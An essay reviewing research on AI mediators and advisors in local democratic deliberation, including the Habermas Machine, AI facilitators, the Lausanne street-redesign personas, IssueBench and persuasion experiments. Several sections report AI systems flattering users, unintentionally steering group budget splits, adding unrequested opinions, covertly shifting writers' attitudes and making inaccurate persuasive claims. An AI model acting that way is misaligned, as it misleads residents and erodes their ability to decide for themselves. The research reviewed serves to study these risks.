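Equal scores give a 50 percent chance, and a one-point lead gives a 73 percent chance. The score depends on what the member wrote, so the same statement can score well for one member and badly for another.

The system then holds a simulated election with the predicted rankings as ballots. It uses the Schulze method, which compares the statements two at a time. A statement that beats every other one wins, as option A would have in the earlier example with 11 voters. If no statement does, the method applies a further rule. Near-copies of a statement don't split its vote, which is important when one model has written all the candidates.

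The system repeats this process to produce several winning statements, which the real members rank. Each member then writes a private criticism of the top-ranked statement. The system uses these criticisms and the original opinions to write revised statements, and the members rank those too. Finally, they choose between the top-ranked first draft and the top-ranked revision. The researchers stopped after one round of revision, but a group could continue for as many rounds as it liked.

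A busy clerk would probably skip the simulated election by pasting five opinions into a chatbot and asking for a consensus statement. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by many of the same researchers, attributes the members' approval mainly to that election. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much larger general-purpose model, did worse at predicting the rankings than the researchers' small specialized model. A newer model might do better, but a clerk could also ask for four drafts and let the members rank them.

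### Better than an amateur mediator

To compare the system with people, Tessler and colleagues recruited 75 groups of six and picked one member of each at random to mediate. These mediators received training and could earn a bonus for each statement the group preferred. The other members preferred the AI's statement 56 percent of the time and the human's 44 percent.

The AI's lead over the amateur mediators was modest. Its statements were also longer, averaging 126 words compared with 105 for the humans, and people tend to rate longer statements higher. Members still agreed more with the AI's statements after the researchers controlled for length. A separate panel of 155 people rated the AI's statements clearer and more informative, but found no significant difference in how fairly the two sets of statements summarized opinions or whether they included the minority's view. The AI wrote a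 statement in seconds, while the human mediators needed several minutes, and for a town committee that speed may matter more than quality.

Criticism clearly improved the statements. Members preferred the revised version to the first one 64 to 68 percent of the time. People might like whatever they have put more work into, so the researchers ran another test in which everyone wrote criticisms but some of the revised statements came from a system without access to the criticisms. Members ranked the statements that took account of their criticisms higher.

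The groups also became less divided. The researchers measured this by subtracting the percentage of members in the minority from the percentage in the majority, so a group split four to one scores 60 and a unanimous group scores 100. The average score rose by about 8 points. One person changing sides in a group of five moves the score by 40 points, so this rise is roughly equivalent to one person joining the majority in every five discussions. In the first of three large samples, the share of unanimous groups rose from 23 to 39 percent.

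In another 75 groups, members read and rated one another's opinions without any group statement, and their divisions did not shrink. Tessler and colleagues conclude that mediation, not exposure to other views, reduced disagreement. But members of these groups didn't talk to one another either, so the study can't show whether the Habermas Machine reduces division more than ordinary conversation would. It also doesn't show that AI mediation reduces division more than human mediation, since opinions seem to have converged in much the same way in rounds where the human mediator's statement won.

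### What happens to the minority?

A system that looks for the most popular statement might ignore whoever disagrees. To check this, the researchers used another model to place every opinion and statement on a line from "no" to "yes". They then estimated how much weight each statement gave to the minority's position:

S = wm + (1 − w)M

S is the statement's position on the line, m is the minority's position, M is the majority's, and w is the minority's weight. Minorities made up 29 percent of their groups on average, and w was also 0.29 in the first drafts. It rose to 0.36 after the criticisms, probably because the first drafts leaned toward the majority, so the minority had more to criticize.

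The line is a rough measure, since an opinion's place on it explained only about 41 percent of the variation in how strongly people said they agreed or disagreed. A statement could also sit at the right point on the line and still leave out the minority's reasons. And 0.36 is an average, so the system could still have got it wrong in some groups. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, a 2026 paper on voting rules for such systems, argues for rules that guarantee minorities some influence in every group and let them rule out the statements they dislike most.

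After the discussions, the majority had grown in 29 to 32 percent of the rounds that began with a disagreement and the minority in 20 to 26 percent, so minorities won people over less often than majorities did. Extra weight in the text is also a smaller concession than it looks. In the town with 60 road supporters and 40 park supporters, a sympathetic paragraph about parks would cost the road supporters nothing, while building four parks would cost them 40,000.

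### An assembly without experts

Most participants came from an online recruitment site, so the researchers also ran a trial with 200 people whom the Sortition Foundation, a non-profit that organizes citizens' assemblies, had selected to resemble the UK population. These participants met online in small groups for an hour a week over three weeks in 2023 to discuss nine national questions. They approved of the statements about as much as the earlier participants had, and they also became less divided.

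Opinions across the groups tended to move the same way on five of the nine questions. Support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60 to 75 percent, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39 to 51 percent. Opinions on Brexit did not move. The researchers found no significant link between the direction in which groups moved and the direction in which the AI's statements leaned. But this analysis was exploratory, and three of the five shifts were only marginally significant.

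The trial left out the stage where a citizens' assembly hears from experts. None of the questions had an answer an engineer could check, and none came with a budget. A group could agree to raise the minimum wage without saying who would pay or which shop would close. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that the system doesn't check facts, so ill-informed opinions may lead to an ill-informed statement. In the invented town, five residents who had never heard of the blockage upstream could have approved a well-written statement in favor of the drains.

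Private writing makes that mistake harder to catch. If a resident mentioned the blockage in a 65-word opinion, the group statement might not include it. At a meeting, somebody would probably have asked where it was.

### Is it deliberation if nobody talks?

In *Computation and Deliberation*, published in Communications of the ACM, technology ethicist Henrik Skaug Sætra argues that deliberation is a social process, and that people come to understand one another's values partly through the friction of arguing in person. The researchers measured whether members agreed with a statement, but not whether they had come to trust or respect one another. Sætra also worries that people will examine a statement less closely if they think a machine must be neutral.

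Tessler has conceded part of this. At a public talk in 2025, Jose L. Marti of Pompeu Fabra University asked whether the system helps people reach agreement through argument or only collects what they already agree on. According to The GovLab's *The Peacemaking Machine* (2025), Tessler called the method "minimally deliberative" and suggested combining it with ordinary discussion. *Beyond Moderation*, a working paper from Stanford, describes something similar that other researchers have built, in which people talk to one another online and vote on AI-written consensus statements between rounds.

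Tessler and colleagues replied more fully in 2026. They point out that people who write privately face less social pressure, and that participants in the original study almost never reported feeling pushed toward a view. They regard it as an open question whether a group needs trust and empathy to produce a good proposal, but accept that a lack of trust could undermine the proposal later. That risk is serious for local plans because the participants may have to maintain something together afterward, unlike five strangers who discuss Brexit for 15 minutes. The shared pump in Baltistan broke down because people could not tell where their money went, and a better-worded plan would not have fixed that.

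Another objection is that agreement is the wrong goal. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarizes several critics who make it. Among them, Volpe argues that Habermas himself never wanted discussions organized to end in consensus, and Palomo Hernández points out that choosing what a system should maximize also means choosing what deliberation is for.

Tessler and colleagues answer that "common ground" can mean a list of what the group agrees on and what it still disputes, not only a shared opinion. Members can accept such a list as accurate without giving up their own views. A council would often find it more useful than a consensus statement because it shows which questions are left to decide. But this reply mostly describes what such a system could do. The system they tested produced statements of shared views, and they had trained it to win as much approval as possible.

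Everyone in the study had agreed to join and knew that an algorithm wrote the statements. Sharoff contrasts its results with a survey of 1,850 people in Germany, which suggests that some groups are much less willing to accept AI in deliberation. If those people stay away from a town's process, the participants will be happy with it even though the town as a whole may not be. People in a town's process may also have more at stake than those in the study did. The system assumes that people write what they think, and Tessler and colleagues warn that some may learn to exaggerate their views to pull the statement toward them.

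### Can a statement please everyone and decide nothing?

A statement such as "We want a safe, attractive town center with good access for all" would probably win the approval of shopkeepers, cyclists and drivers, but it wouldn't settle whether the council should remove the parking spaces. Tessler and colleagues recognize this danger, at least for large groups. They write that with hundreds of members, a system that maximizes approval might produce "short, bland statements that say little of substance".

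Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026), in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, tested whether vagueness really does win approval. Their measure is practical. They take a statement and a set of specific cases, and ask different people whether the statement would permit each case. If x is the average answer, where 1 means "permits" and 0 means "prohibits", the statement's ambiguity in that case is

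d = 4x(1 − x)

d is 0 when everyone gives the same clear answer, 0.36 when answers split nine to one, and 1 when half say yes and half say no. The statement's ambiguity score is the average of d over all the cases.

The researchers scored the vagueness of statements that the Habermas Machine had written for groups with members on both sides of a question. When a statement was vaguer, fewer members strongly agreed with it and more agreed slightly or were neutral, but the share who disagreed hardly changed. In four online consultations, one about ride-hailing in Taiwan and three about climate policy in Austria, vaguer proposals were no better at attracting support from both of the main opinion groups.

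This evidence is encouraging but not conclusive. One of the researchers, Michiel Bakker, also helped to build the Habermas Machine. Because there were so many statements to score, the team used a language model in place of the people judging the cases, and in the one area where they compared it with real people, the correlation was only 0.48. They also did not vary the wording of the statements experimentally, so something other than vagueness may explain the pattern. And a statement can be clear without deciding anything that costs money. For example, "We oppose removing any parking spaces" doesn't say where the cycle lane will go.

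A committee can easily borrow this method. Before members approve a draft about the town center, the advisor could list four or five cases, such as removing six parking spaces outside the bakery or closing the square to cars on Saturdays. Each member then notes privately whether the draft would allow each one. If they disagree about the bakery, they need to clarify the draft or discuss the issue further. The committee shouldn't just ask a chatbot whether the draft is vague, because such ratings matched people's disagreements poorly.

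### When the group has money to divide

*Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026), also from Google DeepMind, studied groups that did have a budget. The researchers let 879 people influence how to divide a $7,200 donation among nine charities. Groups of three discussed three charities at a time in a five-minute live text chat, and each person then proposed a split. Groups that agreed more closely had more influence on the final donation.

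The larger of the two experiments, with 675 people, compared three kinds of discussion. In one, the group was on its own. In another, an AI facilitator summarized what people had proposed. In the third, the facilitator watched for common problems, such as a group agreeing before anyone had given a reason, and asked questions. Every group tried all three, in random order.

Neither facilitator made groups agree significantly more. There was little room for improvement, because the typical group in the first round already scored 91 out of 100 for agreement after its discussion. People still clearly preferred having a facilitator. Many said it made the discussion more inclusive, but participation was about as unequal as before. People wrote 14 messages per discussion, compared with 15 before.

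The facilitators did change where some of the money went. Groups gave the Global Fund for Women 5.5 percentage points less with the questioning facilitator than with no facilitator, and 3.8 points less with the summarizing one. The transcripts suggest this happened because, when one person proposed an unusual split, the facilitator often repeated it in a summary, and the number then influenced the group more.

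Parisi and colleagues call this steering, and it was unintentional. They had not designed the study to test for such shifts, and five-minute discussions among strangers are easier to sway than a committee that meets for months. But an advisor can easily avoid the suspected cause. If it repeats one member's figure, it should repeat everyone's, with the names or the number of people behind each. The chair could also ask members to write down their own figures before the advisor summarizes anything.

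### Two chatbots and a street in Lausanne

A real planning question involves facts that residents have to learn first. In an experiment for *Beyond the Townhall*, Hausladen, Argota Sánchez-Vaquerizo and colleagues (2026) adapted a planned street redesign in Lausanne, Switzerland, and asked 200 people online to imagine that they lived in the city and had to vote on it. The plan would add bike lanes, trees, benches and water-absorbing paving, and remove parking spaces.

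Everyone first received the same briefing on six subjects, from traffic to biodiversity. The researchers thought a chatbot shouldn't replace the briefing, because people can't ask about things they don't know exist. Half of the participants read it on a web page with pictures, and the other half watched it as narrated 360-degree videos of the street. The video group remembered more, including more of the numbers.

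Participants then talked to two AI personas, first Flo and then Gustavo. Both drew on a set of facts the researchers had prepared from the city's planning documents. The table compares the two personas, using figures and comments from the study.

| | Flo, the factual persona | Gustavo, the reflective persona |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Answer directly from the prepared facts and point out gaps | Ask open questions, reflect people's views back to them and raise trade-offs |
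| Average turns per participant | 4.7 | 7.8 |
| Common subjects | The plan as a whole, funding | Who would enjoy the street, practical obstacles, how the city consults people |
| Typical complaints | Knew too little, sent people to Gustavo | Asked too many questions, flattered people, agreed with everything |

Almost everyone used both personas, Flo and Gustavo, although they could have skipped them. People had longer conversations with Gustavo, but the researchers had instructed Gustavo to keep asking questions and Flo to finish each exchange, so the difference doesn't show that people preferred reflection. About 60 percent found each persona moderately or very helpful, and 53 percent had high trust in the information. People were split on whether they wanted two personas. Some liked having facts kept apart from opinions, while others thought being referred from one persona to the other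 wasted their time. Hausladen and colleagues recommend keeping the roles separate but letting people choose which to use.

The most useful result for a town is that participants' questions revealed a gap in the briefing. It omitted the project's cost and how long the work would take, because the city's own consultation material had omitted them. Among participants, 36 percent asked Flo about the cost and 15 percent about the timing. Flo had the answers, but only the people who asked received them. A council that tested its briefing this way could find the gap and fill it for everyone before the real consultation.

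The AI personas Flo and Gustavo rarely went beyond the prepared facts, which kept them accurate. But they weren't neutral, because those facts came from documents by the city proposing the project. One participant compared them to a "salesperson" for it. More than 80 percent of Gustavo's turns included at least one word about community or the people who would benefit. Eight participants complained unprompted that the personas, especially Gustavo, flattered or agreed too much. The researchers suggest telling a reflective persona to challenge people's views. It would have to challenge supporters as hard as opponents, or the challenges would become another form of steering.

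At the end, 96 percent of participants approved the redesign. The study had no comparison group without the personas, so it can't show whether talking to them affected the vote. Online comments about the real project in Lausanne were mostly hostile. Hausladen and colleagues think the design of the comment sections explains part of this difference. A simpler explanation is that the participants, most of whom lived in Britain, weren't going to lose any parking spaces. The researchers list this lack of a personal stake as the study's main limitation.

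Four participants remained completely opposed to the plan, including one who believed it was a step toward caging people in their neighborhoods. The researchers count it as a limitation that Gustavo could not get these participants to consider other views. It is reasonable to want a persona to correct false beliefs about what the plan contains, but if someone understands the plan and still rejects it, the city should treat that as a valid answer.

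The experiment also tested only preparation for deliberation, because each participant talked to the personas and voted alone. What participants learned may not have lasted until a meeting a week later. Hausladen and colleagues cite an earlier trial of a chatbot about ballot measures in which users had lost their knowledge gains after a week.

### A moderator with nothing to say about the subject

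An AI tool can also help a group without intervening in what its members say. In *Online Deliberation Platform*, Fishkin's Center for Deliberative Democracy at Stanford describes a video platform it developed for deliberative polls. The platform's automated moderator manages a queue of speakers and keeps the group to a timed agenda.

Meta used the platform in October 2023 to consult more than 800 people in four countries about chatbots. A reporter from Democracy Technologies, a publication about digital participation, watched some of the sessions. Participants met in groups of 8 to 12, queued to speak and had 45 seconds each. The moderator encouraged quiet members to contribute and flagged potentially offensive language. The content came from a 50-page briefing, a panel of six experts and the participants.

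The results were mixed. Many people did not realize that they could end their turn early, so the group sat in silence until the 45 seconds ran out. Some kept their cameras off and ignored repeated prompts. A human moderator would probably have solved both problems with a brief remark. Still, the reporter heard plenty of substantial discussion. Tessler and colleagues also cite an evaluation in which people rated discussions on the platform as highly as ones with a human moderator.

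This limited role has an advantage in a divided town because a moderator that never summarizes can't give one member's number extra weight, as the facilitators in the charity experiment seem to have done. But it can't help much with the substance. If nobody asks where the water from the new drains will go, the moderator will call the next speaker. The organizers also keep their influence because they write the agenda. Meta's staff chose the topics with the Stanford team.

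### Camden and South Staffordshire

Few trials have involved a local authority that intended to use the results. In one that began in September 2025, Camden Council in London asked residents what would matter most if they or someone close to them needed care. The council was the first to try Waves, a process designed by the think tank Demos and its partners that alternates between a large online consultation and a small representative group. More than 1,200 residents answered the opening question, and the organizers randomly selected 41 of them, who reflected the borough's population, to discuss the subject in three online sessions.

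Demos tested whether the small groups could manage without a human facilitator. A trained person led part of each session, and participants ran the rest themselves, with automatic prompts for anyone who had not spoken. Some groups sat in silence at first, but they improved with practice. Depending on the session, 83 to 93 percent of participants felt they had been able to share their views.

Those percentages look excellent, but they leave out the people who matter most here. One participant noticed two others who "hardly said a word" and seemed nervous. Several found 10 to 15 minutes too long, although Demos' *Keeping the human in the (Waves) loop* notes that a conversation rarely dries up that quickly with a trained facilitator. The organizers also tried audio-only rooms, in case people would speak more freely. That did not seem to help, and several participants said they would have preferred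 to see each other. Demos, which has an interest in the trial's success, concludes that the case for doing without human facilitators remains open.

The process ended in March 2026, and the council says the findings will inform its strategy for adult social care. This makes the Camden process more realistic than any of the laboratory studies, but it is harder to learn from because no similar group of residents discussed the question without the technology. The question was also about what matters most in care, so residents could name everything they valued without giving anything up.

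The second Waves trial could be a harder test. According to mySociety, a British civic technology charity, South Staffordshire Council is using the process to prepare its next local plan, which sets out where new homes and workplaces may go. Agreement among residents on a general statement about good housing won't be enough, because the council has to decide which villages get the new homes.

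## Does a model know the place, and does it steer unasked?

Planners in South Staffordshire know, or can find out, which villages flood and which have lost their bus service. A language model drafting a plan for the area has to get these facts from the request, from documents it can search or from its training data. If a fact is in none of them, the model usually fills the gap with what is typical of similar places.

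Suppose the clerk of the invented town asks for a plan to stop the main street flooding, and doesn't mention the blockage upstream because nobody has told the clerk about it. Let x be the request, y a possible draft and z the cause of the flooding. The chance that the model produces y is roughly

P(y | x) = Σ P(y | x, z) P(z | x)

where the sum runs over the possible causes. Say that narrow drains cause 90 percent of such floods in the model's training data and blockages cause 10 percent. Say also that the model recommends bigger drains 95 percent of the time when it knows the drains are too narrow, and 5 percent of the time when it knows about a blockage. The chance that it recommends bigger drains is then 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.86. If the clerk mentions the blockage, the chance falls to 0.05.

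Models don't actually work through this sum, and later stages of training also affect their answers, but the sum shows how a missing fact can become a recommendation. The draft will probably propose drains, with a budget and a timetable, and nothing in it will mark the cause of the flooding as a guess. That steers the deliberation, even though nobody intended it. The same can happen with values: if the request doesn't specify whether to measure flood damage in money or in households affected, the model will probably use the more common measure.

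### What models get wrong about a place

The best models of late 2026 are extremely good at well-defined technical problems, including research problems in mathematics. They can calculate how much water a drain will carry if given its width and slope. Local facts are harder because they differ from place to place, change often and may appear on only one web page.

Voting rules are a good test of this kind of knowledge. Before the American midterm elections of November 2026, a nonprofit put common search queries about them to seven AI services. In an October sample, 13.9 percent of the answers on how to vote contained a wrong or outdated fact, and 5.9 percent could have led someone to miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step (Innovating for the Public Good, *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, 2026).

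One in three of Claude's answers on voting was wrong or outdated, compared with one in four of Copilot's and one in ten of ChatGPT's. *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026, for NPR) reports that Anthropic, which makes Claude, thought some safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its interface for developers. The nonprofit says it got similar results on the ordinary website. The services refused to answer, failed or gave no answer for 32 percent of the voting questions in Spanish, compared with 14 percent of the same questions in English.

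Error rates also depend on what the testers ask and what they count as an error. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that Forum AI found at least one factual error in nearly 36 percent of four chatbots' answers about elections. The nonprofit found a clear factual error in only 5.1 percent of all its answers.

A town's own facts are probably harder still. Election rules are on an official website, but the blockage upstream may be known only to the people who live by the river. The services in the nonprofit's test did cite local and regional news more often than national news (17 percent of citations versus 10.8 percent), but a web search can't find facts that nobody has published.

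### Seventy-seven simulated Chicagoans

A model that has the relevant numbers can still lean toward one option. *Addressing the alignment problem in transportation policy making* (Yan, Dai and Nie, 2025) simulated referendums on how to pay for buses. The 27 packages on offer combined three levels each of sales tax, fare and driver fee. A conventional planning model estimated each package's effect on travel times and costs, and which package would give residents the greatest total benefit. Language models then voted as residents of Chicago's 77 community areas, using the estimated times and costs. Each ranked five packages, and the researchers found the winner by repeated elimination.

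| City | Who chose | Sales tax | Fare | Driver fee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago | Planning model | 1.5% | $0.75 | $0.50 |
| Chicago | GPT-4o, in 10 of 10 votes | 1.0% | $0.75 | $0.50 |
| Chicago | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in 6 of 10 votes | 0.5% | $0.75 | $0.50 |
| Houston | Planning model | 1.5% | $0.75 | $1.00 |
| Houston | GPT-4o, in 10 of 10 votes | 0.5% | $0.75 | $1.00 |

In the other four Chicago votes, Claude's simulated residents chose the same package as GPT-4o's. Both language models' choices were close to the planning model's but had a lower tax.

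The simulated residents may have shared real Chicagoans' preference for low taxes, since voters often dislike taxes. The study can't show whether they did because it didn't compare their votes with the opinions of real residents. The instructions may also have encouraged this preference. The researchers told each simulated resident to consider income after taxes and fees, money left for non-essentials, and access to daily destinations. Two of these three considerations concern household money, and the researchers did not test other wordings.

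When the researchers added figures on each area's income, spending and use of public transport, the two models no longer had any winning package in common. GPT-4o kept the tax at 1 percent and Claude at 0.5 percent. A council using such a simulation to draft a tax proposal could end up with twice the tax rate just because it chose one company's model over the other's. Both models date from 2024, so newer ones may vote differently, but a council would still have reason to try more than one.

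The planning model isn't neutral either. When Yan, Dai and Nie had it maximize the benefit to the worst-off traveler instead of the total benefit, the driver fee in the best package for Chicago under that goal was $1.00, up from $0.50. Few of GPT-4o's simulated residents voted for that package. A council that adopted the package that won the simulated vote would have made an ethical choice without discussing it.

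### Opinions nobody asked for

People ask models to write things more often than they ask them to vote. *IssueBench* (Röttger, Hinck and colleagues, 2025) tested which opinions appear in a text when the request doesn't contain any. The researchers extracted 3,916 templates, such as "write a blog about", and 212 political issues from real conversations with chatbots. Each issue had a neutral, a positive and a negative version, which makes 2,490,576 prompts in total. They ran 1,000 of the templates on eight models, and one of those models classified the responses on a five-point scale from entirely in favor to entirely against.

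The researchers counted a model as having a default position if at least half of its responses to the neutral version of an issue fell at the same point on the scale. GPT-4o-mini had one on 180 of the 212 issues. Its position was neutral on 69 of these, including the ethics of abortion, and leaned one way on the other 111. Few people would object to some of these leanings, such as its opposition to domestic violence. But it also consistently favored helping the homeless and reducing carbon emissions, which residents can disagree about when a town is deciding where to put a shelter or whether to remove parking.

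A clerk can't easily check for this by asking a different chatbot, because the other seven models, from the Llama, Qwen and OLMo families, had almost the same leanings. No two models differed by more than 0.02 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1.

Röttger and colleagues could compare the models with American voters on 20 issues, and the models were closer to Democrats than to Republicans on 17 of them. The voters were volunteers on a website, and the 20 issues may not represent American politics as a whole. The researchers also can't tell what caused the leanings. A model trained to encourage fairness and kindness might write in favor of same-sex marriage even if its developers had no partisan aim.

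Clear instructions largely overcome these defaults. GPT-4o-mini consistently wrote a positive text when asked to on 167 of the 212 issues, and a negative one on 197. It often added a point from the other side, which Röttger and colleagues count as a distortion because the user didn't ask for it. Residents might welcome the addition in a briefing, but it could weaken their case in a grant application.

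The effect on residents who disagree is more worrying. The more consistently the model wrote purely positive texts about something by default, the less often it wrote purely negative ones on request (correlation −0.65). If two groups of neighbors each use the model to write to the council about a homeless shelter, the group that wants the shelter may get the stronger letter.

All eight models were current in November 2024, and developers have since released much more capable ones, so these numbers shouldn't replace a test of the model a town uses. Anyone can run IssueBench on a newer model and add local issues such as parking and zoning.

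### Suggestions that change the writer's mind

People may not reliably correct a slanted draft. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some had an AI assistant that suggested text for or against social media. The slant affected what they wrote, according to 500 independent judges, and the opinions they gave in a survey afterward.

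*Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues* (Williams-Ceci et al., 2026) reports two further experiments with 2,582 people in total, one of them using GPT-4. In an example from Scientific American, someone writing about whether the death penalty should be legal might see a suggestion that it should not be. Participants' attitudes moved toward the assistant's position by nearly half a point on a five-point scale, according to PsyPost's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. Even people who used none of the suggested words shifted. Most participants did not notice the bias, and warning them about it made no difference.

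The researchers had slanted these assistants on purpose, so an ordinary model's defaults would probably have less effect. But the result suggests that a town can't rely on an on-screen notice that AI text may be biased, and that a committee member's opinion may shift even if they reject every suggestion. A group could reduce the risk by having members write down their own views before anyone opens the assistant.

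A model that edits a finished text can also change its argument. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) found that some texts argued for entirely different conclusions after a model had rewritten them. *Reactive Writers* showed that people can weigh only the suggestions they see, so a clerk who asks a model to tidy up the committee's recommendations should compare the new version with the old one, point by point.

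### When the advisor argues openly

An expert advocate tells residents which option it supports, so they know what to argue against, but they may still find its arguments hard to resist. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults talk to one of 19 models instructed to persuade them of a position, across 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. A control group had no such conversation.

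Under average conditions, a conversation moved people 9.4 points toward the model's position. A conversation with GPT-4o was 41 percent more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same model. A month later, 36 to 42 percent of GPT-4o's effect remained.

The models persuaded people mainly by giving them a lot of information. The most effective instruction was to concentrate on facts and evidence, and each additional factual claim was associated with a gain of about 0.3 points. Tailoring the argument to the person added less than half a point on average. A model trained by similar methods to win a group's approval might learn to present many facts, whether or not the group needs them.

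The models' claims also became less accurate. Across all the experiments, 81 percent were accurate, but when the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts and evidence, only 62 percent of its claims were, compared with 78 percent under other instructions. The errors don't seem to be what persuaded people, because telling a model to make things up did not make it more persuasive. A committee that asks for the strongest case for its plan should probably ask for a shorter one and check every claim in it.

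Newer models have done well against people skilled at persuasion. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared people with models that included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20. The table shows, in percentage points, how far each group of people moved opinion and how much further the models moved it.

| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion | AI's lead |
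|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Returning elite debaters, after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The models' replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers limited a model to roughly human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. They changed length and speed together, so it isn't clear which mattered more. A town could reasonably adopt both limits, but an advisor that argues as well as a coached debater still has a strong advantage over a volunteer on a planning committee.

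These experiments used text conversations with one person at a time, and the models were instructed to persuade. In a committee, other members can object. If the advisor argues that new drains will prevent most of the flooding, a member who lives by the river can point out that the water comes from a blockage upstream.

Selection and wording are much harder to object to than open argument. If the advisor lists the drains and the riverside path but leaves out the hall, members who never thought of repairing the hall won't notice the omission. If it describes the path as "an investment in resilience" and the hall as "a building repair", both phrases are accurate and nobody is likely to complain. Open argument may change more minds in a single conversation, but the group knows it is happening and can ask for the opposite case.

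### Do different towns get the same plan?

A shared advisor could make towns' plans more alike, even if every committee approves its own draft. The closest large-scale evidence comes from petitions. In 2023 Change.org added a tool that writes a petition from a short description. The United States, Britain and Canada got full access eleven weeks before Australia. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues, 2025) compared how petitions changed in those countries and in Australia, to separate the tool's effect from changes happening everywhere.

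More than half of the petitions written with access to the tool appear to have been AI-generated. The median petition, previously 110 words, became about 54 words longer. In titles, words like "stop" and "let" gave way to "implement" and "establish", and the titles tended to become less specific. The average similarity between petitions rose by 23 percent. The researchers measured this by converting each petition into a list of numbers that represents its content and comparing the lists.

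Some of that rise may come from the extra length. *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* (2026) reports that this common measure responds to text length. The less specific titles are a separate sign that local detail was disappearing, and they may matter more to a town than the rise does.

Independent raters found petitions better written and more persuasive when the writers had access to the tool, but these petitions were no more likely to attract signatures or comments. Corpus and colleagues suggest that the tool may not have improved the substance, that readers may have suspected AI, or that people may have put less effort into promoting a petition they hadn't really written. They could not test which explanation was right. The last one should concern any town that relies on residents to maintain what they plan, as the villages in Baltistan did.

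A shared assistant can also pull writing toward a particular culture. *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2024) found that suggestions moved Indian participants' writing toward Western styles. *Technohybridism* (2026), which reviews this and similar studies, notes that most cover a single session or a limited sample. Such studies can't show how years of using the same tool would affect village plans.

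Two towns with the same kind of blocked culvert should probably both clear it, so similar plans aren't necessarily bad. They are a problem when the towns have different needs. A committee can check for this by replacing the town's name with that of a neighboring town and asking which sentences would become false. If none would, the draft contains little about the town. *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance* (2026) suggests that assistants with different roles might give writers a wider range of ideas than one general assistant, although more assistants can distract people. Using a different company's model for each role might not help much, given how similar the models in IssueBench were.

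### The cost of staying silent

An advisor could avoid much of this steering by adding nothing to what residents tell it, but then it would leave their mistakes in the plan. Suppose the committee believes its grant can pay for the hall, but the advisor has read the rules and knows the grant covers only flood protection. If the advisor writes the application without mentioning this, the town will lose the money.

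Models can be good at correcting false beliefs. In NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), chatbots debunked false stories about three quarters of the time. Mike Caulfield, who studies how people check information online, told NPR that a teacher whose students did as well with an ordinary search engine would be "ecstatic". Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, said that search tools were never neutral either. A committee without an AI advisor would still get its facts from somewhere, perhaps from a consultant who had written a very similar plan for another town.

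The advisor can add facts without hiding its guesses if it lists the guesses separately from the draft. For the flooded street, the list might begin, "I assumed that the flooding comes from narrow drains. Has anyone checked upstream?" Someone who lives by the river could quickly correct that. The list won't include every assumption, because a model may not identify all of its own, especially those about values, so the committee should still ask which options the advisor considered and left out.

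## How should the advisor act when priorities and expert advice conflict?

Even after residents have corrected the advisor's guesses, a committee may choose a plan the advisor would not have recommended. Anthropic and OpenAI publish instructions for their models that bear on what the advisor should do then, but they wrote them mainly with one person and one request in mind, and a town plan belongs to many people.

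### What developers tell their models

Anthropic trains Claude partly with *Claude's Constitution*, a document that describes how the company wants it to behave. In it, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) ask the model to respect users' decisions about things "within their own life and purview", meaning the matters a person has the right to decide. For example, if a programmer wants a bug fixed in a way the model disagrees with, the model can voice its concerns but should then try to fix the bug the programmer's way. If it notices other bugs, it should point them out without necessarily fixing them. The authors add that someone who asks for help with the flow of an essay probably doesn't want its content changed.

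These examples apply well to drafting. A clerk who asks the advisor to tidy up a plan has not given it permission to change the recommendations, and a mistake in the budget is like the other bugs in the programmer's code.

Askell and colleagues give the model a strong duty not to deceive people and a weaker duty to volunteer information. They count selective emphasis and misleading but technically true statements as deception. They also want the model to give balanced perspectives on controversial topics by default, though the operator (the business or public body that deploys the model) can turn this off, for example to help students practice debating. They suggest that the model treat its replies as policies, because many people send it similar messages. It can imagine 1,000 different users sending the same request and choose the reply that works best across all of them.

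OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec. When OpenAI introduced an earlier version in *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, it said its models should avoid "steering users with an agenda". The current version dates from October 29, 2026. OpenAI explains in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that models now need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgment where their instructions run out. One of the current version's five core values is human agency, meaning strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). The model should approach questions objectively unless someone explicitly asks for a particular perspective. So a committee that seems to like the hall should still get a balanced briefing, unless it asks for the case for the hall.

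In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes OpenAI's warning against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". OpenAI says the model may raise overlooked consequences and help people reflect, but should not treat its prediction of their eventual decision as one they have already made. In local planning, this would rule out an advisor that writes down what residents would supposedly want if they knew more.

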